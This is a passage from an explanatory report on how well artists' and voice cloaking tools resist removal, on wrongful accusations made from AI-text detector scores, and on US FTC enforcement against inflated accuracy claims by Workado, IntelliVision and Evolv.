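Nobody can change the cloak on copies a collector already has. A user can replace the pictures on their own website, and somebody who starts collecting afterwards may find only the new versions. But replacement does little against a collector who kept the old ones. When half of a person's pictures had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, Celeb1M's error rate fell from 100% to 6%.

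The argument also works only if old pictures stay useful, as they do for faces. If an artist develops a new style, old pictures would help only with imitating the old one, but many artists earn their living from a style that buyers recognise.

The least certain premise is that a model that can defeat the cloak will appear. In the test, LowKey worked against all six existing face recognition models and failed only against the one adapted from CLIP, and the researchers knew of no real system built that way. Still, AI models for images have improved greatly since 2021, and a cloak has to withstand all of them. The test also made the collector's job easier by using tidy celebrity photographs and only one cloaked user at a time, but harder by counting only the system's top guess, whereas police could work through a list of 50 candidates.

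Even a perfect face cloak would come too late to protect most adults, because a collector could ignore photographs posted since cloaks appeared and use older ones. A cloak would be most useful to people with no photographs online, who also have the most to lose if they are falsely assured of protection.

### What people saw in the imitations

No formula reliably measures whether a picture captures an artist's style, so Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) used human judges in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool originally meant to stop fake pictures of particular people. For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, they cloaked 18 pictures, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and generated images from ten prompts. They did this once without trying to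 weaken the cloak and once with each of four methods for weakening it.

Five online workers compared each image with one from a generator trained on the same artist's uncloaked pictures. In one study they chose the better-looking image, and in another the one closer to the artist's style. For each artist,

success rate = (times people preferred the imitation based on cloaked art) / (10 requests × 5 people)

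A rate of 50% means the cloak made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well. With the best single method, the median rate was above 40% for all three tools. The method did about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the generator's earlier training on famous painters' work doesn't explain the result.

The cloaks still had some effect, since just over 40% is below the 50% expected if they had none. Hönig and colleagues describe the best imitations as indistinguishable on average from those based on uncloaked art. That description fits better when the forger tries all four methods and keeps the best image. This comparison favors the forger, who gets four attempts against one, but a real forger can also try four times.

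Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to defeat it. People preferred 30% of the imitations based on Glazed art, while the makers' evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues think small differences in the training software caused most of the gap. If so, some forgers will get past part of the protection by accident, and a tester who uses only the maker's training software will overestimate how well the cloak works.

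Protection also varied widely between artists, which the average doesn't show, though each artist's rate is based on 50 judgments per question and could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The artists with stronger protection tended to be those whom the generator imitated badly even from uncloaked pictures. Without an uncloaked comparison, testers would mistake the generator's failure for protection by the cloak.

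The judges weren't artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose flaws in tools meant to protect them. A few agreed that the imitations worked, but there were too few of them for a statistical result. Ordinary people are reasonable judges of whether an imitation could take customers from an artist, though they may miss differences that a painter would notice.

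Ben Zhao, who co-leads the Chicago team, told VentureBeat that Glaze 2, released after the study, gave "even stronger protection". Hönig and colleagues retested it with one cartoon-style artist and found more visible marks but no better protection against their best method. Version 2.1 then added changes aimed at that method. The Glaze Project website now offers version 2.2 and promotes its support for new graphics cards, not stronger protection.

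### LightShed and general-purpose image models

Nightshade depends on companies training on pictures cloaked with it without noticing. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built LightShed, a system that detects cloaked pictures and removes the cloak. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged no ordinary ones. LightShed also works on Glaze, but the abstract gives no detection rate for it. In its press release, the University of Cambridge calls the 99.98% "accuracy", but the figure is only the share of Nightshade pictures detected.

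At that rate, about 200 of every million Nightshade pictures would get through, spread over many concepts. False alarms would hardly matter either, because a company that wrongly discards a picture has plenty of others, whereas a student may face a hearing after a false alarm.

Artists might still get what they want if a company throws out every picture that LightShed flags, because it then won't train on their work. Removing the protection is the bigger threat because it makes the pictures usable again. The abstract describes removal as effective but doesn't include a rate, so an auditor would need to measure how well a model learns from the cleaned pictures.

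Glaze and Nightshade had a combined 8.8 million downloads by 2025, according to the LightShed project page, which cites a Forbes article. The number of artists who rely on the tools may be much smaller, because one person can download several versions.

Attackers may no longer need a specialised tool like LightShed. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) ran eight case studies with general-purpose image-editing models that anyone can use. The models defeated six kinds of protection, including cloaks against style imitation and face manipulation, without any adjustment for the particular tool. They also did better than specialised attacks in the four case studies that compared the two. People who judged pictures protected with Mist preferred the general-purpose models' results to LightShed's.

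More capable models removed the protections better than weaker ones, which is consistent with the timing argument. The team also redesigned two of the protections to resist this attack, but the models still removed them. In four of the case studies, the published figures are the best of eight variants, so one casual attempt might do worse, though a forger who can see the result can try again.

### Voices

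Voice cloaks add faint sounds to a recording so that cloning software produces a different voice. Zhiyuan Yu, Shixuan Zhai and Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis presented one such tool, AntiFake, in 2023. They tested it against five speech synthesisers and reported a protection rate above 95%, even against systems they had not used to design it. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission chose Zhang's DeFake, which works on the same principle, as one of the winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge.

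*De-AntiFake* (2025), by Wei Fan and colleagues, tested voice cloaks against a forger who cleans the recording before cloning the voice. Existing cleaning methods removed much of the protection from several cloaks, though the clones were still worse than those made from uncloaked speech. The team's own cleaning method narrowed the gap further. Voice cloaks may therefore leave a forger with a poorer clone, but a 95% figure from a test without cleaning doesn't show how well they work against one who cleans the recording first. Hönig and colleagues expect their criticism of image cloaks to apply to audio too, but they didn't test audio cloaks.

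Voices are also harder to keep cloaked than paintings, because scammers may need only a short sample, which they can take from a friend's video or record by phoning the victim. Testers should report how good a clone scammers can make from hours of cloaked speech and ten seconds of uncloaked speech. They should also test cloaked recordings after uploading them to social media and downloading them again, because compression alone might weaken the cloak.

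### The makers' reply

The University of Chicago team responded to Hönig and colleagues on the Glaze website. It confirmed that their best method had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. But it argued that the method destroys details of the original art along with the cloak, especially in faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Art with smooth surfaces and flat colours is more vulnerable. The team says version 2.1 is stronger than earlier versions, though results still vary between artists.

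The Glaze team and its critics disagree mainly about whether to offer imperfect protection at all. The team compares Glaze to antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters, which are valuable even though attackers sometimes get past them. Forgers harm artists every day, so a tool can do a lot of good before somebody breaks it. The team believes most artists understand that the struggle is continuous and will apply new versions to their pictures as needed. It promises to be open with them about the risks and thinks its critics underestimate artists' resilience.

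Nightshade's makers also rely on deterrence. According to Scientific American, Zhao argues that Nightshade makes it more expensive to train on pictures without permission, which could push companies to pay for licences. This can work even if Nightshade is breakable, as long as companies find licensing cheaper than cleaning up the pictures.

The comparison with firewalls is only partly right. A firewall update protects everything behind the firewall from the next attack, but a Glaze update doesn't protect pictures that a forger has already copied. The argument that cloaks make forgery harder is stronger, because many forgers are lazy and some will choose an easier victim. But how much harder would have to be measured, and the reply doesn't give a figure. Hönig and colleagues used simple methods and ready-made tools, and Pleimling and colleagues think an attacker with little skill could do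 the same. Nightshade has a similar problem if a company can screen its whole collection with one program. At a hundredth of a cent per picture, screening a billion pictures would cost $100,000, which is probably much less than licensing them.

The team also overstates its critics' message by summarizing it as a call not to release imperfect tools. Hönig and colleagues warn that unreliable protection can leave artists worse off than caution would, and they ask for very strong evidence before people rely on it. A maker could address much of that criticism by describing the tool more carefully.

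The websites and announcements don't always match the modest claims in the reply.

| What users read | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|
| Taking a screenshot, cropping, compressing, smoothing or adding noise does not "break Glaze", according to the University of Chicago | Too strong. Hönig and colleagues found that one of the simple changes on this list significantly weakened the cloak by itself |
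| Glaze is not permanent, because a future algorithm could overcome it | Fair, but incomplete. The methods that worked best against Glaze 1.1.1 already existed when Glaze came out |
| There are "currently two known attacks against Glaze" | Out of date. The list omits LightShed |
| Nightshade's effect survives cropping, compression and smoothing, according to TechSpot's *Nightshade, a free tool to poison AI data scraping, is now available* | This may hold for ordinary edits, but LightShed can remove the cloak |

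The Glaze page states the tool's limits, and more prominently than many companies would. But an artist who reads that none of the usual tricks work could reasonably stop reading there. The university's announcement, UChicago News' *UChicago scientists develop new tool to protect artists from AI mimicry*, is even less cautious and states plainly that the tool "protects artists".

### Who hears about a flaw first

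Researchers who break a cloaking tool have usually told its makers. Spawning, a company that runs its own opt-out service for AI training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it seemed to have bypassed an early version of Glaze and was sharing its findings with the developers. Hönig and colleagues told the makers of all three tools before publishing, and the Glaze team thanked them.

The arguments have mostly been about what the tests proved. The IMPRESS team, which published a method for removing Glaze in 2023, also shared its paper and code. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) said they had run the code and found several limitations, including that IMPRESS relied on automated scores instead of human judges and worked poorly on artists who weren't already famous. Both were fair objections to the IMPRESS paper. Hönig and colleagues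 then tested with human judges and work by living artists, and concluded that the main idea behind IMPRESS was sound.

The Glaze team first assessed the new attack using its own reconstruction. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added results from the original attack and acknowledged that it produced better pictures than the reconstruction. Artists who read only the first assessment would have thought the attack was weaker than it was. The Glaze team couldn't share its own code in return, so the researchers had to test the finished program. The researchers later publicly questioned whether the team's handling of the matter served its users.

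The usual rules for disclosing software flaws don't fit cloaks well. With ordinary software, researchers often stay silent until the maker has a fix, and users who install it are then safe. A fix for a cloak can't reach pictures that others have already copied, and artists keep posting work with the weak version while researchers stay silent. But publishing a working attack at once helps people strip the cloak from years of old pictures. The best compromise is probably to warn users quickly about the flaw and limit access to the attack code, which the LightShed team gives only to researchers who ask.

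### What a fair test requires

The test has to be adaptive. The testers should have a budget of time and money fixed in advance, and the maker should not choose their methods. If they fail to break the cloak, the report should state the budget, since specialists with a month might break a cloak that students could not break in two days.

Tests of cloaking tools should include models that the maker did not design against, some of them released after the cloak. An auditor can do this without waiting several years by testing 2026 models on pictures that people cloaked with a 2023 version of the tool. Some test portfolios should contain a few uncloaked pictures or a mixture of cloak versions, as most real portfolios do. The report should include results for the worst-protected people as well as the average, because users can't find out which group they belong to.

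Testers should also record the working hours, computing cost and skill that each successful attack required, along with any loss of quality in the imitation. VentureBeat reports that Glaze 2 takes roughly two minutes per picture on some older graphics cards, so an artist would need nearly seven hours to cloak 200 pictures. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures to imitate an artist. A forger who can clean a picture in one minute would therefore need 18 minutes to clean that many, but if cleaning takes a specialist a week, most forgers will give up.

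A maker could then publish a dated claim, such as this one for an imaginary tool: "In tests on 1 December 2026 with 40 artists and the five image generators listed below, people preferred imitations based on art cloaked with version 3.1 in 12% of comparisons. After two specialists spent three days and $200 trying to defeat the cloak, the figure was 38%." The claim should expire after perhaps six months. The retest should use the same cloaked pictures, because opponents may already have them.

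## What wrong results and misplaced trust cost people

The person harmed by a tool's mistake is often not the person who chose the tool. When a detector wrongly flags an essay, the student faces the charge, but the school chose the detector. A bank's customers likewise have no say in the system that checks identity documents presented in their name. When a scam-detection app marks a fraudulent message as safe, the person who loses money has usually installed the app themselves. People who take more risks because they feel protected have also nearly always chosen the tool, but they may have known about it only from its advertising.

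The evidence on these three harms is uneven. Court rulings and news reports document wrongful accusations in detail. A victim who loses money after an app misses a scam will probably blame the scammer, so few records mention the app. The evidence on extra risk-taking is mostly self-reported.

### Students accused on a score

In November 2024 Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor ran it through the AI detector in Turnitin, a program that universities use to check for plagiarism, and got a score of 100%. Newby denied that AI had written the essay and sent Adelphi results from two other detectors, both of which put the chance at 0%. Adelphi upheld the charge and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second alleged offence could have meant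 expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

In January 2026 a state judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The professor had emailed Newby advising him to contest the charge, and the judge thought this undermined the accusation. Adelphi had also denied him an adviser, ignored his two detector results and let the official who issued the finding decide the appeal.

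The court did not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS News reported that it found Newby had not used AI. Newsday reports that Adelphi argued the professor had also considered the essay's content and drawn on ten years of grading. Newby's two 0% results wouldn't have shown who wrote it either, because a "human" result is weak evidence. The judge did not grant his request for tuition and costs.

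Schools have done better in court when they had evidence beyond a detector result. The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, over an exam he sat in August 2024, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in February 2026. The hearing panel did not rely on detector results, according to Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*. Its evidence was missing citations, irrelevant sources, repeated excuses, inconsistent testimony and the graders' own ability to recognise AI writing. The graders' judgement is probably the weakest of these, since graders can make false accusations too. In Massachusetts, a federal court backed a high school that had penalised a student for undisclosed AI use. Turnitin had flagged the assignment, which also cited books that don't exist, according to The Decoder's *US court ruling backs schools' right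 to penalize students for AI cheating*.

A student on Yale's executive MBA programme alleges that the university flagged his exam with GPTZero, pressed him to confess and suspended him without giving him a proper chance to defend himself, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) listed the case as pending in June. It also reported that no court had ruled a detector unlawful in itself, and that decisions so far had depended on whether the process was fair.

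The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, published four AI cases in July 2025, each with a different outcome. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes a student whose work Turnitin had flagged. A university panel recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had only mentioned looking up synonyms on Google, because English was not their first language. The university lowered the student's overall degree mark by 10%. The OIA partly upheld the student's complaint and asked the university to reconsider, though it accepted a separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

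Another OIA case involved invented references, which are a strong sign of AI use. The student supplied earlier drafts and the correct sources, and the university agreed to reconsider because it hadn't explained why it rejected this evidence. The OIA upheld a third complaint, from a student who said a long delay before their viva (an oral examination) had affected their memory of the work. It rejected the fourth, from a student who had admitted in a viva that AI helped write their dissertation.

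### Universities that switched the detector off

Accusing a student of using AI to cheat can harm them even if the university later drops the case, as an investigation by Australia's ABC News shows. Australian Catholic University took six months to clear a nursing student called Madeleine, and in the meantime her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate job (Bergin, 2025, *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*). Nobody can confirm that, but employers saw an incomplete transcript for months while her case was still undecided.

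Internal documents showed nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals at ACU in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. But documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. The number of wrongful accusations is unknown, because ACU may have dismissed cases against some students who had used AI and punished some who hadn't.

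ACU turned off the detector on 17 March 2025, at first as a pilot, according to ACU's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025). Bergin reports that the university had known about problems with it for more than a year. Accusations seem to have continued. That September a student complained online that someone had accused them of using AI to make up a patient's heart rate.

Vanderbilt University, in Tennessee, switched off Turnitin's AI detector after calculating how many papers it might have wrongly flagged. The university had checked about 75,000 papers in a year, and Turnitin reported a false positive rate of about 1%, which implied roughly 750 false flags (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). That figure is an estimate based on Turnitin's own rate, not a count of students the university accused. Saint Joseph's University, in Philadelphia, also removed the feature, according to its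 student newspaper (The Hawk, *University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin*).

### Writers who lose work without a hearing

Students can usually appeal when a detector flags their work, but freelance writers have no such right against a client. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent a prospective client a writing sample and was told that several detectors had flagged it as machine-generated. McGraw says she wrote every word. The client paid for her samples but hired someone else, and told NPR that the decision came down to experience and fit. McGraw believes she lost the job because of the detectors. There is no way to tell who is right, and McGraw did not press the issue.

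Because of the accusation, she also now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, in the hope of looking human. Many writers whom no detector has ever flagged may be doing the same, but the evidence is anecdotal.

NPR's other example is a clearer error but a less serious one, since nobody had accused the writer of anything. In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane ran passages from her own 2019 book through a detector, which reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, says detectors that look for predictable wording may flag published books because language models predict text from their own training data unusually well.

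A false flag is harder to undo once it has been published. A scientific paper based on Pangram's results identified three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as AI-generated. When James Taranto of the Journal ran them through the detector again, one came back as fully human, one as 44% AI and one as 100% AI, Requarth reports in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*. The writer of the 44% piece said he doesn't use AI, and the writer of the piece rated fully human said he uses ChatGPT to check grammar. The changed results don't show which ones were wrong, but they're a good reason not to name people based on a single scan.

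### Whether people follow a wrong verdict

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts with pictures and asked whether the claims were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong. Labels helped a little with false claims illustrated by AI pictures. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

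But people in the groups with labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated by AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated by genuine photographs. They seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, though the labels were only about the pictures. People kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong. The effects were small, but the same mistake could lead someone to trust a scam because an app showed no warning.

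*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, a study of written lies, comes closer to a disciplinary decision. It found that people rarely accused others of lying when they had no algorithm to consult. Only a minority asked for the algorithm's verdict, but they almost always followed it, even when it meant accusing someone. The algorithm was better than people at spotting lies, so following it was often sensible. Still, a teacher who pastes an essay into a detector has also asked for a verdict, and may be just as unlikely to overrule it. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that people wrongly rejected an AI's confident accusations, so deference probably depends on the setting. These experiments didn't involve real disciplinary panels, whose members have more time and more evidence.

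### Whether protection makes people careless

The evidence on false assurance is thinner. In *A Two-Week In-the-Wild Study of Screen Filters and Camera Sliders* (2026), people tried physical privacy covers for their phones. Nine said they had stopped taking their usual precautions, such as dimming the screen or turning it away from strangers, and ten said they were more willing to use their phones in public. These changes show false assurance only if the filters worked less well than people believed; if they did work, using the phone more freely was a benefit.

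*Imago Obscura* (2025) tested an AI assistant that points out privacy risks in photographs and helps people hide the risky details. Participants reported more confidence about sharing pictures, and one felt more comfortable posting photographs they had held back. Participants also said they were more aware of the risks, so the tool may have made some of them more careful.

Neither study involved a cloaking tool, so it is unknown how often people post private photographs because they trust a cloak, or how often artists rely too heavily on Glaze, though both are plausible. A direct test would give half the participants a cloaking tool and count the pictures each group posted over several months.

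### What people miss without a tool

Unaided people make many mistakes too. In an online listening game, players recognised 72.7% of genuine voice recordings in one study and only 64.1% in a later one, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, 2026). The detector in the game averaged above 93% in both studies, though detectors typically do worse on recordings from everyday life. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people did measurably better when they judged audiovisual deepfakes again after feedback on each one, but they still made many errors and their confidence often didn't match their accuracy.

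An imperfect tool can still help. The review *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which 865 people used detectors of varying accuracy to spot phishing websites. Those who relied more on the detector were better at avoiding the sites.

Cheating also harms people who never chose a detector, including students who do their own work. Do cites a survey showing that the share of British undergraduates who put AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* had to close temporarily to new work in 2023 after submissions doubled to more than 2,000 a month. Its editor, Neil Clarke, told NPR that he doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results.

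A scam detector can miss most scams if it doesn't consider the whole conversation. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a detector that does. It recognised 126 of 128 scam conversations, but only 32 when they limited it to judging each message separately. On a collection of romance scams, the limited version found about 7%. Someone who pastes each message from a new online partner into a checker could therefore get months of reassuring results while the scam goes on. Adnan and colleagues mention a Frenchwoman who lost €830,000 to scammers who used AI to pose as Brad Pitt, though they don't say whether she had used a detector.

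### How many errors are acceptable

A detector used to warn people about scams and one used to bring disciplinary charges against students can need very different limits on false positives, even if they are equally accurate. The table gives a hypothetical example with invented costs, in which both detectors catch 90% of what they look for and the school punishes everyone its detector flags.

| | Private scam warning | Disciplinary charge |
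|---|---|---|
| Who chose the tool | The person who gets the warning | The school |
| Cost of a wrong flag | $1, for a few minutes spent calling the bank | $10,000, for months of stress and perhaps a lost job |
| Cost of a miss | $10 on average, if one missed scam in 50 costs the user $500 | $100, for an unearned grade |
| Items checked | 1,000 messages, including 10 scams | 1,000 essays, including 100 by AI |
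| Benefit from correct flags | 9 × $10 = $90 | 90 × $100 = $9,000 |
| Wrong flags that would cancel the benefit | 90 of 990 genuine messages | Fewer than 1 of 900 honest essays |
| Highest acceptable false positive rate | About 9% | 0.1% |

If *b* is the base rate, *m* the false negative rate, *L* the cost of a miss and *H* the cost of a wrong flag, then

highest acceptable false positive rate = (1 − *m*) × *b* × *L* / [(1 − *b*) × *H*]

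Adnan and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary conversations and 6.6% of harmless ones designed to resemble scams. Both rates would be acceptable for the private warning but far too high for the charge. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a paper on another scam tool, also accepts extra false alarms, because a real authority can usually reach people another way, while money lost to scammers often can't be recovered.

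The 9% limit is too generous because 10 of every 11 warnings would be false at that rate, and most people would soon stop reading them. The 0.1% limit is also too generous because the calculation sets the school's benefit against the harm to an honest student, who gets nothing in return. A school should therefore aim well below the rate at which harm and benefit balance.

A school can also reduce the harm from each wrong flag. If a flag led only to a private conversation about the student's drafts, and a wrong flag cost the student $100 instead of $10,000, the acceptable rate would rise to 10%, provided the conversation identified cheats equally well.

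### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is never to take away a grade, a job or a place on a course because of a score alone. Turnitin itself advises universities not to use its AI report as the only basis for action against a student. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) says that irregular patterns in a student's work raise a question but aren't enough on their own to settle it.

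ACU's emails suggest that a written rule isn't enough. The University of Melbourne's guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, tells staff that a high score is not proof and suggests using the detector only on texts of more than 300 words. But Farrago, the university's student magazine, reports that staff often fail to distinguish a flag from evidence. Universities could check this by counting the charges that rest only on a score, and they could publish the number.

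Accused people also need a real chance to respond. OIA's *Casework note* places the burden of proof on the university, which should tell the student in writing what they may have done wrong and share all the evidence, including the detector's report. The university should also consider notes and drafts, ask whether disability or a second language could explain the writing style, and give reasons for its decision. The Newby ruling also supports access to an adviser and an appeal to somebody who didn't make the original decision. Requests for evidence should have limits. ACU staff asked students for their internet search histories, a practice the university says it has since ended.

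Clarke advises editors that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". This protects a writer's reputation, but a writer who gets an unexplained rejection can't contest the flag that led to it. An editor who is otherwise interested in a piece could ask about drafts before deciding.

The wording of results matters because many users see nothing else. NPR (2025) reports that a teacher sent Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI on an assignment. Taken literally, the score meant that she probably hadn't. A percentage to two decimal places looks far more precise than it is. A clearer result would read "some features of this text resemble AI writing, but this does not show that AI wrote it".

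A scam-detection app that finds nothing suspicious should say what it checked and warn that the message may still be a scam. It should also tell users to call the bank or relative on a number they already have before sending money. Makers of cloaking tools could advise users to post only pictures they would be willing to post without the cloak.

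## What the law requires of accuracy claims

Consumer law limits what makers of detectors and cloaking tools can advertise, though they can mostly word their results as they like. A company that publishes an accuracy figure in the United States, Britain or the European Union must be able to produce evidence for it. None of the three sets a minimum accuracy for these tools, so an inaccurate detector is legal if its maker describes it honestly.

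### Evidence before the advertisement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on advertising (FTC, 1984) requires a company to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it. Such a claim implies that the company has grounds for it, and people would rely on it less if they knew there were none. The FTC can therefore win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence, or substantiation, when the advertisement ran, without proving that the product doesn't work.

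How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. These factors favour a strict standard for an AI-text detector sold to schools, because a false claim can lead to a student being wrongly accused and scoring a few thousand texts costs little. An advertiser that chooses to claim a very high accuracy rate takes on the job of testing the extra texts needed to support it.

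If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, the company must have it. A company that writes "tests prove" needs tests, and one that writes "third-party verified" presumably needs an outside party to have verified whatever customers take the phrase to cover. Evidence the company gathers after making the claim doesn't undo the violation, though the FTC may drop a case or write a narrower order if the claim turns out to be true.

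### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold tools for writing marketing copy. From November 2022 it also offered an AI Content Detector on its website, free for short texts and a limited number of checks. Between September 2023 and August 2024, customers could pay $49 a month for unlimited use. Workado claimed that the detector could tell human from AI writing with 98.3% accuracy, and that its training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. It also advertised that the detector would flag human writing that sounded robotic, which most buyers would consider a false positive.

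According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado did not build or train the model behind the detector. Students in Norway made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it online as "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. They did not use blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from the other AI models that Workado named in its advertising, such as Claude and Bard.

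Workado took the 98.3% from the students' published results for academic text and did not test the detector on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The students had also published results for a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The 53.2% is therefore a catch rate, but the FTC called it the "accuracy rate" in an April 2025 press release and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model passed 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human texts and wrongly flagged about 4%. The FTC also cited "independent testing", but the students who did it, though independent of Workado, were testing their own model.

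None of this justifies Workado's claim, since even 74.5% is far below 98.3%. But the complaint gives no false positive rate, even though it opens by warning that detectors can get students wrongly accused of cheating.

### What the final order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, settled the case without Workado admitting wrongdoing or paying anything. It covers any Workado product that claims to detect AI-generated or AI-altered content. The company may not make claims about how well such a product works without "competent and reliable evidence", meaning evidence that qualified people gathered objectively with methods their profession accepts. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement and send the FTC four annual compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088.

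The most useful part for an auditor is the list of records Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They include the test protocol, the data and their sources, the number of items of each kind, and the steps taken to keep training texts out of the test. Workado must also document why the test material suits the way customers use the product, which it failed to consider for the 98.3% figure. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep any study or complaint that contradicts the claim.

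The order sets no test method, sample size or minimum accuracy. Workado could sell a detector that catches half of all AI text, provided its advertising said so and the evidence supported it. Leaving the method to the profession would work well if the profession had an agreed method, but it doesn't. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing. Detector testers also disagree on how to score a "mixed" verdict.

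The order also doesn't specify how long a test stays valid. Workado's evidence must be timely whenever it repeats a claim, so an earlier test would do if it were still recent enough. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets the requirement more strictly, as meaning that the company must test again and update its software every time. The lack of a time limit matters because a detector can start missing text from a new AI model within weeks.

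Customers have no right to see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty for Workado to post a statement of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such duty, though one sentence still refers to a provision on a "Public Statement". The FTC says it made no changes after the public comments, so the analysis probably described an earlier draft.

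### IntelliVision and Evolv

IntelliVision sold face recognition software that its parent company built into home security systems. In its *Complaint*, announced in December 2024, the FTC challenged IntelliVision's claims that the software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and could not be fooled by a photograph or video. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

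IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to NIST, which publishes test results under each company's name. As of December 2023, the algorithms were not among the best 100 at matching two pictures of the same person, and their error rates varied with sex and region of birth. Published test results also showed that Workado's claim was false. Homeland Security's test results for identity checks would be harder to use against a company's claim because they are anonymous.

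Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, argued in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that "bias" has several defensible meanings, and that a company that doesn't say which it means must have evidence for every reasonable one. One reasonable meaning of "unbiased" is equal error rates across groups, which IntelliVision's software didn't have. By the same logic, a company that advertises "99% accuracy" without defining it should need evidence that its detector both catches 99% of AI text and recognizes 99% of human text as human, since customers could reasonably take the claim to mean either. The FTC hasn't said so in a detector case.

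The FTC's *Decision and Order* for IntelliVision requires "competent and reliable testing", while Workado may also rely on other kinds of evidence. IntelliVision must record the dates, methods and results of each test, and the number of images and people it included. The company may use an outside laboratory but doesn't have to.

When the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, more than 800 American schools had the company's walk-through weapon scanners. According to the FTC, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would find weapons and ignore harmless belongings, but the school had to choose between the two when it set the sensitivity.

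Evolv had also promoted a test by a university sports-security centre as done by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove unfavourable findings from the report and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. NBC 5 Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version with fairly good results and withheld a 52-page version in which the scanner detected only 58% of knives. This part of the case is the most relevant to detector companies that cite outside research.

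The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about detection, false alarms or test results, and lets some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv paid nothing. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company disputes the allegations and says the FTC did not challenge the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

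The Evolv settlement included no payment, partly because of a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. Ferguson (2024) explains that the section of the FTC Act used in the case now allows only orders about future conduct. Holyoak (2024), another commissioner, opposed the right to cancel but supported the rest of the settlement.

### American policy in 2026

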